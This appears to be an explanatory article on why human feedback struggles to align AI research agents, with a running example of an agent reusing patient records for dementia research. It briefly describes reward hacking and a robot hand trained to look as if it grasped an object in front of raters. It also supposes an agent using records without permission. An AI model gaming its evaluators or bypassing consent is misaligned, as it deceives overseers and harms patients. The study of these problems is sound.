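# Limits of human feedback for aligning AI research agents in ethically complex work

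## What is an AI research agent, and how does it learn from human feedback?

AI research agents are systems built on language models that carry out research tasks over many steps. They search the literature, write and run code, analyse data and draft reports, and some control laboratory equipment. Developers shape these agents partly with human feedback, meaning people's ratings, comparisons, corrections and approvals of the agents' work. The method became popular with chatbots, where a rater reads two short answers and picks the better one. Research is harder to judge than short answers, and some of it raises ethical questions on which thoughtful people differ, such as what researchers may do with patients' data. How far human feedback can align research agents' behaviour with what people want and value depends on who gives the feedback, how much of it there is, how far people agree, and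 what a model learns from it.

### From an answer to an investigation

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines an agent, roughly, as a language model with tools, running in a loop. The model picks an action, a tool carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent is a research agent when the system, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research. Someone who uses a chatbot for research but chooses every step is therefore not using a research agent.

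A scientist gives Kosmos, a system made by Edison Scientific, a dataset and an open-ended objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), an average run uses about 200 separate agent sessions, which together execute 42,000 lines of code and go through 1,500 papers. Each run produces three or four reports. In 2026, Edison Scientific announced that it would deploy Kosmos across Pfizer's research and development, with access to the drug company's own data.

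OpenScientist is a free, open-source system for biomedical work that accepts data including electronic health records. By default, it runs ten cycles (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026, *OpenScientist*). In each cycle, it reviews its findings so far, runs new analyses, searches the literature and updates a running file of results.

Researchers call the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one task a trajectory. In *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) write the actions as a₀, a₁, …, a_T, which a policy (the rule for picking actions) selects given a goal and a set of tools. A chatbot's single answer is close to a trajectory with one action, and a rater can read it in full, which is not feasible with 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener and colleagues had expert scientists check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The scientists found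 79.4% of the statements accurate overall, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted data and literature together. Outsiders often cannot inspect the trajectory either. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

An agent's actions can also affect the world directly. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risks of AI scientists* that a language model can describe a chemical reaction, while an agent connected to a robot can run it.

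### A study of old patient records

Suppose a hospital collected patient records for research on heart disease, under a consent form that mentions no other purpose. Years later a research agent has the task of finding early signs of dementia, and these records would help. Some way into its planning it can:

- (A) proceed with de-identified records, from which the hospital has stripped names and other direct identifiers;
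- (B) first ask a research ethics committee for a waiver, meaning permission to use the records without asking each patient again;
- (C) drop the study.

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews studies on people before they start. Each option has advantages. Option A produces results soonest and hides patients' names from anyone reading the data, though people can sometimes re-identify patients from what remains. Asking for a waiver leaves the decision to the committee set up to make it, but this takes longer and the committee may refuse. Dropping the study follows most strictly what the patients signed, but future patients would not benefit from whatever the records would have shown.

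Much of what an agent learns about its work comes from experiments and other checks. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes this feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy. An experiment can refute a hypothesis about dementia, but no experiment can show whether the agent should have used the records. For the choice between A, B and C, developers therefore have to rely on people's judgement, given either case by case as ratings or in advance as written principles.

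### How ratings become behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Somebody has to specify that reward, which is very hard for many real tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. A badly specified reward can lead to reward hacking, where the system scores well through a loophole that defeats the designer's purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets the reward from people's judgements instead. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps, which developers repeat.

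Learning from human feedback begins with collecting judgements. The model produces two outputs for the same task, such as two study plans, and a rater picks the better one. Raters can also give scores, corrections or written comments, but comparisons are standard. Raters can only judge what they see. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by rating flat images of it. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight, where it appeared to be grasping the object. In the patient-records case, a rater who sees only the finished dementia report may be unable to tell whether the agent asked anyone's permission.

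Next, developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes an output and returns a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If plan B scores 2 and plan A scores 1, the chance that a rater prefers B is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer.

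Developers fit the reward model to the raters' choices by adjusting it to make those choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the sum of −ln P over all the comparisons. At the scores above, a rater who picks B adds 0.31 to that sum and a rater who picks A adds 1.31, so the surprising choice affects the scores more. If 73 raters out of 100 pick B, the sum is smallest when the gap between the scores is about 1. The fitted model can then score plans that no rater has seen, which is necessary because people could never rate as many outputs as the training needs.

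Finally, developers train the original model against the reward model. The original model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. For a research agent, the score may apply to a whole trajectory, with one number for hundreds of actions, or to a single step. Either way, if plans like B outscore plans like A, the trained agent should propose ethics review more often, including in hospitals and countries that none of the raters had in mind.

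The standard formalism, as Casper and colleagues set it out, has one human, H, and a single reward function that describes H's wishes, plus some random noise. They add that reality departs from it in several ways. In the example, the calculation treats the 27 raters who picked A as noise around a common view. They may have been careless, or they may think that patients who gave their records to research would not mind. In the second case, they hold a different view, and the raters never shared a common one.

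### Corrections and approvals during a run

"Human feedback" also covers directing an agent while it works, which is different from training it. Scientists using Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, set goals and constraints and then comment in a chat as the ideas develop. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, call this having a scientist in the loop. These comments change the course of one investigation, whereas RLHF changes the model itself and so affects every later task.

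Roberts and colleagues show what correcting an agent in use involves. They ran OpenScientist ten times on data from 325 participants in an Alzheimer's disease study and checked the results. In early runs the system read empty cells as zeros, so it counted participants with no brain-scan result as having a negative one. It also treated duplicate records as separate people and used a cutoff from the literature instead of the one the study had set in advance. The team addressed these errors by writing more explicit instructions and uploading cleaner data. Nobody retrained the model, so another team with a vaguer prompt could well run into the same errors.

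An approval is stricter than a comment because the agent has to stop and wait for it. If the hospital requires a person to sign off before any agent opens patient records, the agent cannot carry out option A unnoticed, whatever its training inclines it to do. In RLHF, the learning system never waits for the human, which Kaufmann and colleagues count among the method's practical advantages. Corrections and approvals can still affect training, though, because developers can save them from many runs and train on them later. A hurried decision about one study would then help train the agent for all of them.

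### The claim that needs testing

Tang and colleagues wrote a perspective article on the dangers of "AI scientists", their name for research agents with scientific tools. They argue that insufficient, uneven or low-quality feedback may hinder agents' alignment with human values and scientific objectives. They add that developers often struggle to gather enough feedback, and that the feedback they do gather may miss some human preferences, "especially in complex or ethical scenarios". They discuss this problem in only three sentences and give no data. Elsewhere in the article, they propose remedies, including expert approvals and more autonomy for agents as they meet safety targets.

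Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, discuss how to get better ratings of text summaries. They point out that raters paid per summary may hurry and miss errors, that people without scientific training struggle to judge summaries of scientific papers, and that a young group of raters may leave out what matters to older readers. They expect these considerations to apply to other alignment problems too, but they ran no experiment and don't discuss research agents or ethical dilemmas.

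The claim is plausible, but almost any flaw "may hinder" alignment, and what matters is how much. Suppose raters accidentally choose the opposite of what they meant in one answer out of ten. B's share of the choices then falls from 73% to about 68%, and the fitted gap between the plans shrinks from 1 to roughly 0.78. B still comes out ahead, and collecting more ratings makes that order more certain. Random carelessness therefore does fairly modest damage, but a shared mistake is much worse. If most raters have never heard of waivers and prefer A because they think B is pointless paperwork, adding a thousand more raters like them will not correct the mistake. The effect of gaps in coverage also varies. A lack of ratings on patient records might hardly matter if a model generalises well from other cases, or it might matter a great deal. Researchers need to measure scarcity, poor quality and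 missing viewpoints separately, along with the effect of each on the trained model.

### Measuring agreement

Ethical questions have no agreed set of correct answers, so researchers who want to know how good a set of ratings is usually start with inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters agree on the same items. The obvious measure, the percentage of items on which they agree, can make ratings look much more reliable than they are. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and reviews machine-learning papers, and compares its reviewing with that of people. The human benchmark, from a 2021 experiment at the conference NeurIPS, was 73% agreement on which papers to accept. But on a different set of conference papers, a rule of rejecting everything matched 65% of the real decisions. When accepted and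 rejected papers count equally, the human figure drops to 66% and the reject-everything rule to 50%, the level expected from random guessing.

Kappa corrects for agreement that arises by chance. It divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two reviewers each approve 90% of study plans but choose them at random, they would agree on 82% of the plans (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

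Krippendorff's alpha has the same end points and suits messier data. It works with any number of raters, copes with missing ratings, and can treat a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. The formula is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement that chance would produce. (Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the questions in a questionnaire hang together, is a different statistic.)

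The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in numerical scores that comes from differences between the items being scored, rather than from differences between raters or noise. If people score study plans from 1 to 10 and the ICC is 0.25, only a quarter of the variation comes from differences between the plans. Averaging the scores of nine raters per plan would raise the ICC to 0.75, provided their errors are independent. Published ICCs may be for a single rater or for an average, and the two are easy to confuse.

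Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. Hagendorff and Fabi cite two earlier studies in which researchers judged text summaries and agreed with one another in 60% and 73% of cases. In the second study, agreement rose to 95% after the researchers discussed the cases, but Hagendorff and Fabi advise caution about that figure because people in groups tend to conform. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Raters who split over option A may be careless, or they may disagree about what a hospital owes its patients, and kappa, alpha and the ICC are the same in either case.

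## Why is human feedback on research scarce and uneven?

Kappa and alpha require several ratings of each item, but even one good rating of a research agent's work is hard to get. Experts' time is expensive, a single rating has to cover hundreds of actions, and a study's value may not be clear for years. Published papers are a poor substitute for ratings because they record what researchers concluded but little of how they worked.

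### The price of an expert's time

Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train and test AI models, advertised an average rate of $86 an hour in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on the same market, gives a later average of $111, compared with $31 for AI trainers generally. If a trainer paid $31 an hour takes three minutes to compare two chatbot answers, the comparison costs about $1.55. If an expert paid $111 an hour needs eight hours to check one research run, the check costs $888.

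A large AI company can afford that, but it still has to find the people. Mercor's chief executive puts demand at three to four times what his company can supply, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

Scientists are also busy. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) to rate hypotheses that language models had derived from their own work. Of those invited, 6,749 responded, or one for every 18 preprints. They took 15 minutes on average, and the team excluded 22.1% of responses as low quality. Rating five hypotheses on your own topic is about as light as expert feedback gets, and checking a whole Kosmos run, including its code, is much more work.

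The ratings that did come in were useful. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on them, and in 69% of biology pairs it picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated more novel. The best general-purpose reward model they tried judged novelty no better than chance. So expert feedback can teach a model something it lacks, if researchers can collect enough of it.

### One verdict for hundreds of actions

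Suppose an expert spends a day reviewing the dementia study and rejects it. The run contained 200 actions, and perhaps only one was at fault, the decision to use the hospital's records without asking. Working out which action led to the rejection is called credit assignment. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that most tasks give an agent a single number at the end, with no timely feedback on earlier steps. The simplest training methods apply that number equally to every action, so the rejection also makes the agent less likely to repeat the 199 sound ones. This error largely averages out over thousands of runs, because sound actions also occur in runs that succeed, but it may not over a few dozen expert verdicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, adds that the signal per step gets sparser and noisier as tasks lengthen.

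Experts don't always agree on which step caused an agent to fail, even when they have complete logs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked experts to identify the faulty step in 220 failed runs on web and coding tasks. Before the experts discussed their answers, Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the component responsible. Part of the difficulty is deciding what "faulty" means. Chen and colleagues define the faulty step as the one at which failure became inevitable. If an agent plans to use patient records without a waiver, and a checking module meant to catch this approves the plan, the faulty step by their definition is the approval, whereas a rule that picks the earliest error would select the plan.

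Automated methods do worse. The best method Chen and colleagues tested on the logs alone found the decisive step in 30.3% of runs, even when given the task's correct answer. Letting a method rerun the agent from suspect points raised this to 33.3%.

One reason is that the consequences of a mistake are often more conspicuous than the mistake. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the agent to an irrelevant page, and it spent later steps on failed attempts to recover. Their method passes blame backwards. Each step i gets the score

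S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

where Sᵢ measures how far the step's representation inside a language model departs from that of ordinary steps. Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how heavily each drew on step i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much this counts. The step with the highest score is the suspect. With a small open model, the method found the decisive step in 23% to 62% of runs, depending on the test set, and in under half on four of the five sets. Larger models may well do better.

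Feedback is much more useful when it locates the fault. In *HINT-SD*, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) have a model reread its entire failed run, mark up to three faulty steps and comment on each. They then train the model to act at those steps without the comment as it would with it. On a test of multi-step function calls, the success rate rose from 25.9% to 41.9%. A rival method that gives feedback on every step reached 28.3%, and each of its training steps took more than twice as long. The same comment raised success by 8.7 percentage points when placed just before the faulty step, but by only 2.7 when placed at the start of the run.

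It is less certain whether the model marks the right steps, because Yeo and colleagues checked its choices against another model's rather than a person's. The two models chose exactly the same step for 85% of execution errors, but for only 57% of errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation.

*Self-Credit* (2026) tests a method on tasks closer to those of research agents. The method has the model cite turns as critical, compares those turns across successful and failed attempts at the same task, and strengthens the training signal at those turns. It beat the strongest rival methods on "deep research" tasks.

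All of this work starts from a known outcome, usually one that a program can check. Much of it also relies on visible problems later in the run. But an agent that uses the hospital's records without asking gets no error message. The data load, the analysis runs and the report looks good, so nothing later in the run shows where the agent should have stopped, and a person still has to notice it.

### Waiting for the result

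When a run ends, even a careful expert may be unable to tell whether the study was any good. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares how soon different fields find out. A proof checker responds in seconds. A simulation of a new material takes hours and gives only a rough guide to its stability, while trying to make the material can take months. Other scientists can take decades to recognize a result. Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that was thought to be impossible in 1982, met years of hostility, and received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* reports that other scientists seldom cited Charles David Keeling's 1960 paper on carbon dioxide before the 2000s.

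These cases are famous partly because they are rare. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* cites an earlier count in which about 1.3 papers in 10,000 were neglected at first and highly cited later. Citations may therefore be a usable but slow replacement for raters. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) pairs research ideas, labels the more cited one as better, and trains a reward model on the pairs. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) does something similar and calls citations a noisy proxy. However, citations measure uptake, and a study that treats its participants badly can still be influential.

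Judgments about research ethics can also come late. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median retraction came 18 months after publication and 31% took more than three years, although retractions for ethical violations took less time than those for some other kinds of misconduct. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* examines papers from one French institute. Journals have so far issued 64 retractions and 270 expressions of concern for the institute's papers. Several of the papers cited an ethics approval that was retrospective or belonged to different research. Until those notices appeared, training on the papers would have given a model no sign of a problem.

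### What papers leave out

Language models train on many of the millions of published studies that embody researchers' judgements, but researchers write papers to convince readers of a result. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of 8,921 things that someone would need to know or do to reproduce them. Papers also leave out the rejections, revisions and endorsements made along the way, which Liu and colleagues point out are the sort of preference data that training needs.

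Some of what researchers know is never written down. Bisht and colleagues give the example of an experienced scientist who can tell that a result looks too clean but can't fully say why. Failures are easier to write down, but they often go unpublished. *Scaling Science* (2026) reports that in one line of materials research, a model trained on past reactions, including failed ones, recommended conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions human experts chose. Bao and colleagues found that all 26 language models they tested proposed hypotheses of "no effect" less often than scientists did, and they suspect that unpublished null results are the reason.

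The gap in the published record is probably worse for ethical decisions. A paper that uses old patient records may mention that a committee granted a waiver. It is unlikely to describe the designs the researchers rejected, and if they drop the study, there is no paper.

Better records are starting to appear. *Scientist World* (2026) offers about 6,400 hours of research with every revision and experiment logged, but AI systems did the research. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) describes a dataset of human scientists' interventions, including rejected ideas and reasons not to proceed, but the dataset is proprietary.

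### Six months of corrections

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of what such records contain. For roughly half a year, senior researchers ran agents on 26 projects, reviewed them several times a day and stepped in when the research went wrong. The team turned these corrections into a benchmark of 248 cases, also spelt SciPIvot after the principal investigator (PI) who leads a project. Each case pairs the agent's original plan with the senior researcher's corrected version. The test-taker reads the project's files as they stood before the correction and chooses between the two plans. The corrected plan counts as the right answer, and guessing would score 50%.

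In one case, a small language model scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent proposed repeating the test with a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small model and asked for suitable tasks. A later audit found that the scoring program had skipped the step that extracts answers from the model's output, so the same fault would have affected a larger model.

| Test-taker | Project files and both plans, medium effort | Both plans only, medium effort | Best result with project files |
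|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% | 37.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% | 52.0% |

At medium reasoning effort with the project files, four of the five models did worse than chance. The best model result at any setting was 63.5%. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who were new to the projects chose correctly in 182 cases (73.4%), with an AI assistant available to explain the files.

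At medium effort, every model did better without the files than with them. Sun and colleagues point out that the files include the original agent's mistaken explanations. In the coding case, Claude Opus 5 accepted a claim in a progress note that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. Asking the models to review their answers helped only somewhat. Across all five models, the first review corrected 422 wrong answers but spoiled 302 right ones, and the second corrected 264 but spoiled 305.

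These scores don't show how often models misjudge research in general. Sun and colleagues collected 120 model answers per case while building the test and kept only the cases where the answers varied. This removed decisions that models reliably get right or reliably get wrong, and the team did not filter on human answers in the same way. The ten-point gap between the best model and the newcomers therefore applies only to these selected cases.

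SciPIvot also tests scientific judgement, not ethics. Its categories include planning experiments, spotting anomalies and keeping to the research question, but none covers consent, privacy or harm. Still, half a year of close supervision went into its final set of 248 comparisons, which gives some idea of the effort involved. Sun and colleagues suggest training a reward model on comparisons like these but have not yet tried it.

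### Twenty labels from a thousand runs

Ethical questions probably come up less often than badly planned experiments. If 2% of runs raise one, experts who review 1,000 runs will produce 20 relevant labels. With ten kinds of question, such as consent, privacy and animal welfare, that is an average of two labels per kind. At $888 a review, each relevant label costs $44,400.

Two labels often fail to show which of two plans most raters prefer. If 73% of raters prefer one plan, two independent raters will both choose it 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), split 39% of the time, and both choose the other plan 7% of the time. With this level of agreement, two labels for each kind of question would fail to show the majority preference for nearly half of the kinds. A different problem arises when both raters agree. The training loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the raters'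 choice. This loss keeps falling as the gap between the two plans' scores widens, so the labels alone put no limit on how far the reward model can score the winner above the other plan.

Unless developers could pick out the relevant runs beforehand, experts would have to review 50,000 runs to get 100 labels of each kind, at a cost of about $44 million. The labels would also be unevenly spread. If half of the original 20 concerned consent, the other nine kinds would have ten labels between them.

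This calculation assumes that each kind of question needs its own labels. A model that generalised well from questions about consent to questions about privacy would need fewer labels.

### Where feedback is dense and where it is thin

Feedback is most plentiful where a computer can provide it. Developers can run tests on code and put formal proofs through a checker as often as they like. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto American occupations. The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to developers' preference for tasks that are easy to specify and check. Benchmarks show where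 agents get much of their practice and correction, although they aren't human ratings.

Benchmarks cover computing better than other sciences. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that they cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, 15 of 60 in science and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells training data, so it benefits from pointing out gaps. *BenCSSmark* (2026) reports that benchmarks for the social sciences have lagged. Of the 248 cases in SciPIvot, 202 come from applied mathematics and computing, robotics, or AI, and five come from the Earth sciences. All its projects relied on theory, computation or existing data, so none required an agent to plan fieldwork or recruit participants.

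Expert ratings also have gaps. Bao and colleagues invited preprint authors, and 68% of the preprints were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) drew thousands of training examples in each of eight fields from journals' decisions. But its management test set had only 120 research pitches, because the team could recruit a limited number of matched experts. Management is a large field, and a small discipline would run out of experts sooner.

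Fields with little human feedback may be able to use feedback from other fields. Bao and colleagues found that reward models trained on a single field were only slightly better than a general one, even where that field had abundant data, which suggests that scientists share many of their standards for a good idea. It is less clear whether ethical standards transfer as well, since consent rules for a hospital database may not suit an anthropologist living in a village.

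Feedback is also uneven within a single study. In the dementia project, software can test the code hundreds of times, but the choice about the waiver still needs human judgment. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study rated ideas on novelty, feasibility, likely truth and willingness to adopt them, but had no scale for ethics. Some ethical questions can be checked against documents. In the French case, editors could compare an approval with the study that cited it. It is harder to check whether a community would object to what researchers do with its data, and such questions probably produce the fewest labels.

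## Do ratings record what people value?

A rater who chooses asking for a waiver over using the patient records straight away may have a settled view about consent, may have formed one a few seconds earlier, or may have no view and have clicked something because the form required an answer. The dataset entry is the same in each case, and RLHF treats it as a noisy reading of a preference that already exists. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether that preference exists before they debate how to combine the ratings.

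### Answers without opinions

Doubts about whether people's answers reflect real opinions are much older than RLHF. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same policy questions months apart. For many people and many issues, the correlation between the two sets of answers was close to zero. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that well-informed people also give them on questions they have never thought about. Many raters will never have thought about whether a hospital may reuse heart-disease records to study dementia.

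Some people have reasons for their answer but put them together on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In a well-known pattern, people choose option A over option B when asked directly, but give B the higher score when asked for a number. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that answers are unstable because people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. A rater who has just read about a data leak may think of privacy, while one whose mother has dementia may think of treatment.

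Wording can determine which consideration comes to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when a question describes the same facts differently. For instance, a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

A constructed preference can still be worth having. Members of a research ethics committee also form their opinion of a study after reading the application, and a judgement based on the relevant facts may well be better than an opinion they already held. Constructed preferences become a problem when they depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the choice of synonym or the order of two options.

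Perfectly stable answers can also mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. In the dementia study, a rater who thinks a helpful plan delivers results would always pick option A, and one who thinks it keeps the hospital out of trouble would always pick B, even if they agreed completely about what the agent should do. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Training a separate model for each rater wouldn't solve it, because the question itself is ambiguous.

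### Conflicting scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these faults in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, which researchers also use to study differences in values, 100 raters scored how harmful various requests to an AI system were. The team searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a conflict when the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

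Neither figure is an error rate. Of the 136 conflicts in PRISM, 135 involved identical prompts, but only 65 of those also involved identical answers. In the others, the rater may have had a good reason to score the two answers differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Among the 43,933 PRISM pairs covered in an appendix to the same paper, 55% conflict.

The PluriHarms figure is even harder to interpret. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs one request really is worse than the other. One pair compares a question about how a school records grades with one about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters scored the worse request more than 15 points higher in 106 observations. Sensible raters should do this, but the team counts a gap that large as a conflict.

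The cleanest evidence in PRISM consists of 44 cases in which someone scored exactly the same answer from the same model twice and the scores differed by 15 points or more. The average gap was 35 points. The team sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
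| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

The swings are hard to dispute, but the categories are a matter of judgement. One coder assigned them, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. The coder classed all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as support for their scheme, but it largely follows from the coder's judgement that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The team also studied only conflicting scores, so the 57% is a share of the conflicts, not of all ratings. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political questions (three constructed preferences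 and one unsettled view), far too few to show how people rate ethical questions in general.

To examine framing, the team used the three pairs of PluriHarms requests they considered equivalent. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 observations and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

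Such pairs may not be equivalent. A pair about reverse-engineering an app produced large gaps in 22% of observations, but only one version includes the words "without exploiting them". Elsewhere in the study, the team treats a stated wish to avoid harm as a legitimate reason for a lower score.

In the app pair, individual raters often scored the two wordings very differently, but the mean scores were 48.2 and 49.3 because the differences went in both directions. In the reactor pair, the means were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the ratings of the group as a whole. Adding raters would average out the individual differences but would not correct a shift across the whole group. Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is more typical. A follow-up survey by the same team found inconsistent scores in only two of 15 participants (about 13%), too small a sample to give a reliable rate.

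### Asking again a few days later

Retests planned in advance give a better idea of how consistent raters are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people asked questions and compared pairs of chatbot answers. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

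The 68% can be converted to an error rate. If a rater gives their usual answer with probability p each time, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, as if the rater gave the opposite answer one time in five. In the earlier example with plans A and B, this error rate would cut B's share of the choices from 73% to 64% and the fitted gap between their scores from 1 to about 0.57. B would still score higher, provided the errors are random.

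Raters are more consistent with their own earlier scores when the questions are more concrete. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and every repeated score was within one point of the original. This is a lenient test, because two random scores would be that close about half the time. But different raters agreed poorly with one another about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. We would expect this pattern if each person had a stable idea of "similar meaning" but those ideas differed between people.

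Moral choices may be less steady. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which people decided, over several sessions, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw some comparisons more than once and did not always choose the same patient. Kidney allocation is closer to research ethics than greetings are, but the choice is still clearer than the one a rater faces when weighing the privacy of thousands of past patients against a possible benefit to future ones.

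### Removing the inconsistent raters

An obvious response is to drop the raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, whose raters hadn't scored any item twice, so they needed another measure of inconsistency. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random set of that rater's scores

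A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores requests on the same theme similarly. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores had some structure. When the team removed the raters with high ratios, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests.

This large effect doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. The raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the others, so removing inconsistent raters also removes permissive ones and makes the verdicts stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the permissive scores as less stable and warn against giving them equal weight. But a high ratio can reflect either instability or discernment. A rater who gives 5 to a question about an executive's degree and 95 to a request for help with stalking has a high ratio, but is surely a better judge than one who gives every privacy request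 a 70 and has a ratio of zero. In the dementia study, the filter might keep people who object to any reuse of records and drop people who look at the details of each case.

Some verdicts would also change whichever raters were dropped. In the appendix's version of the test, which draws five raters at a time, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The test did not include a randomly chosen half, which would have been a useful comparison.

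Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether filtering produces a better reward model, which is the question that matters most to developers. The usual measure, accuracy on pairs of answers, may not be sensitive enough to settle it. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Developers also can't easily pick consistent raters in advance, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio.

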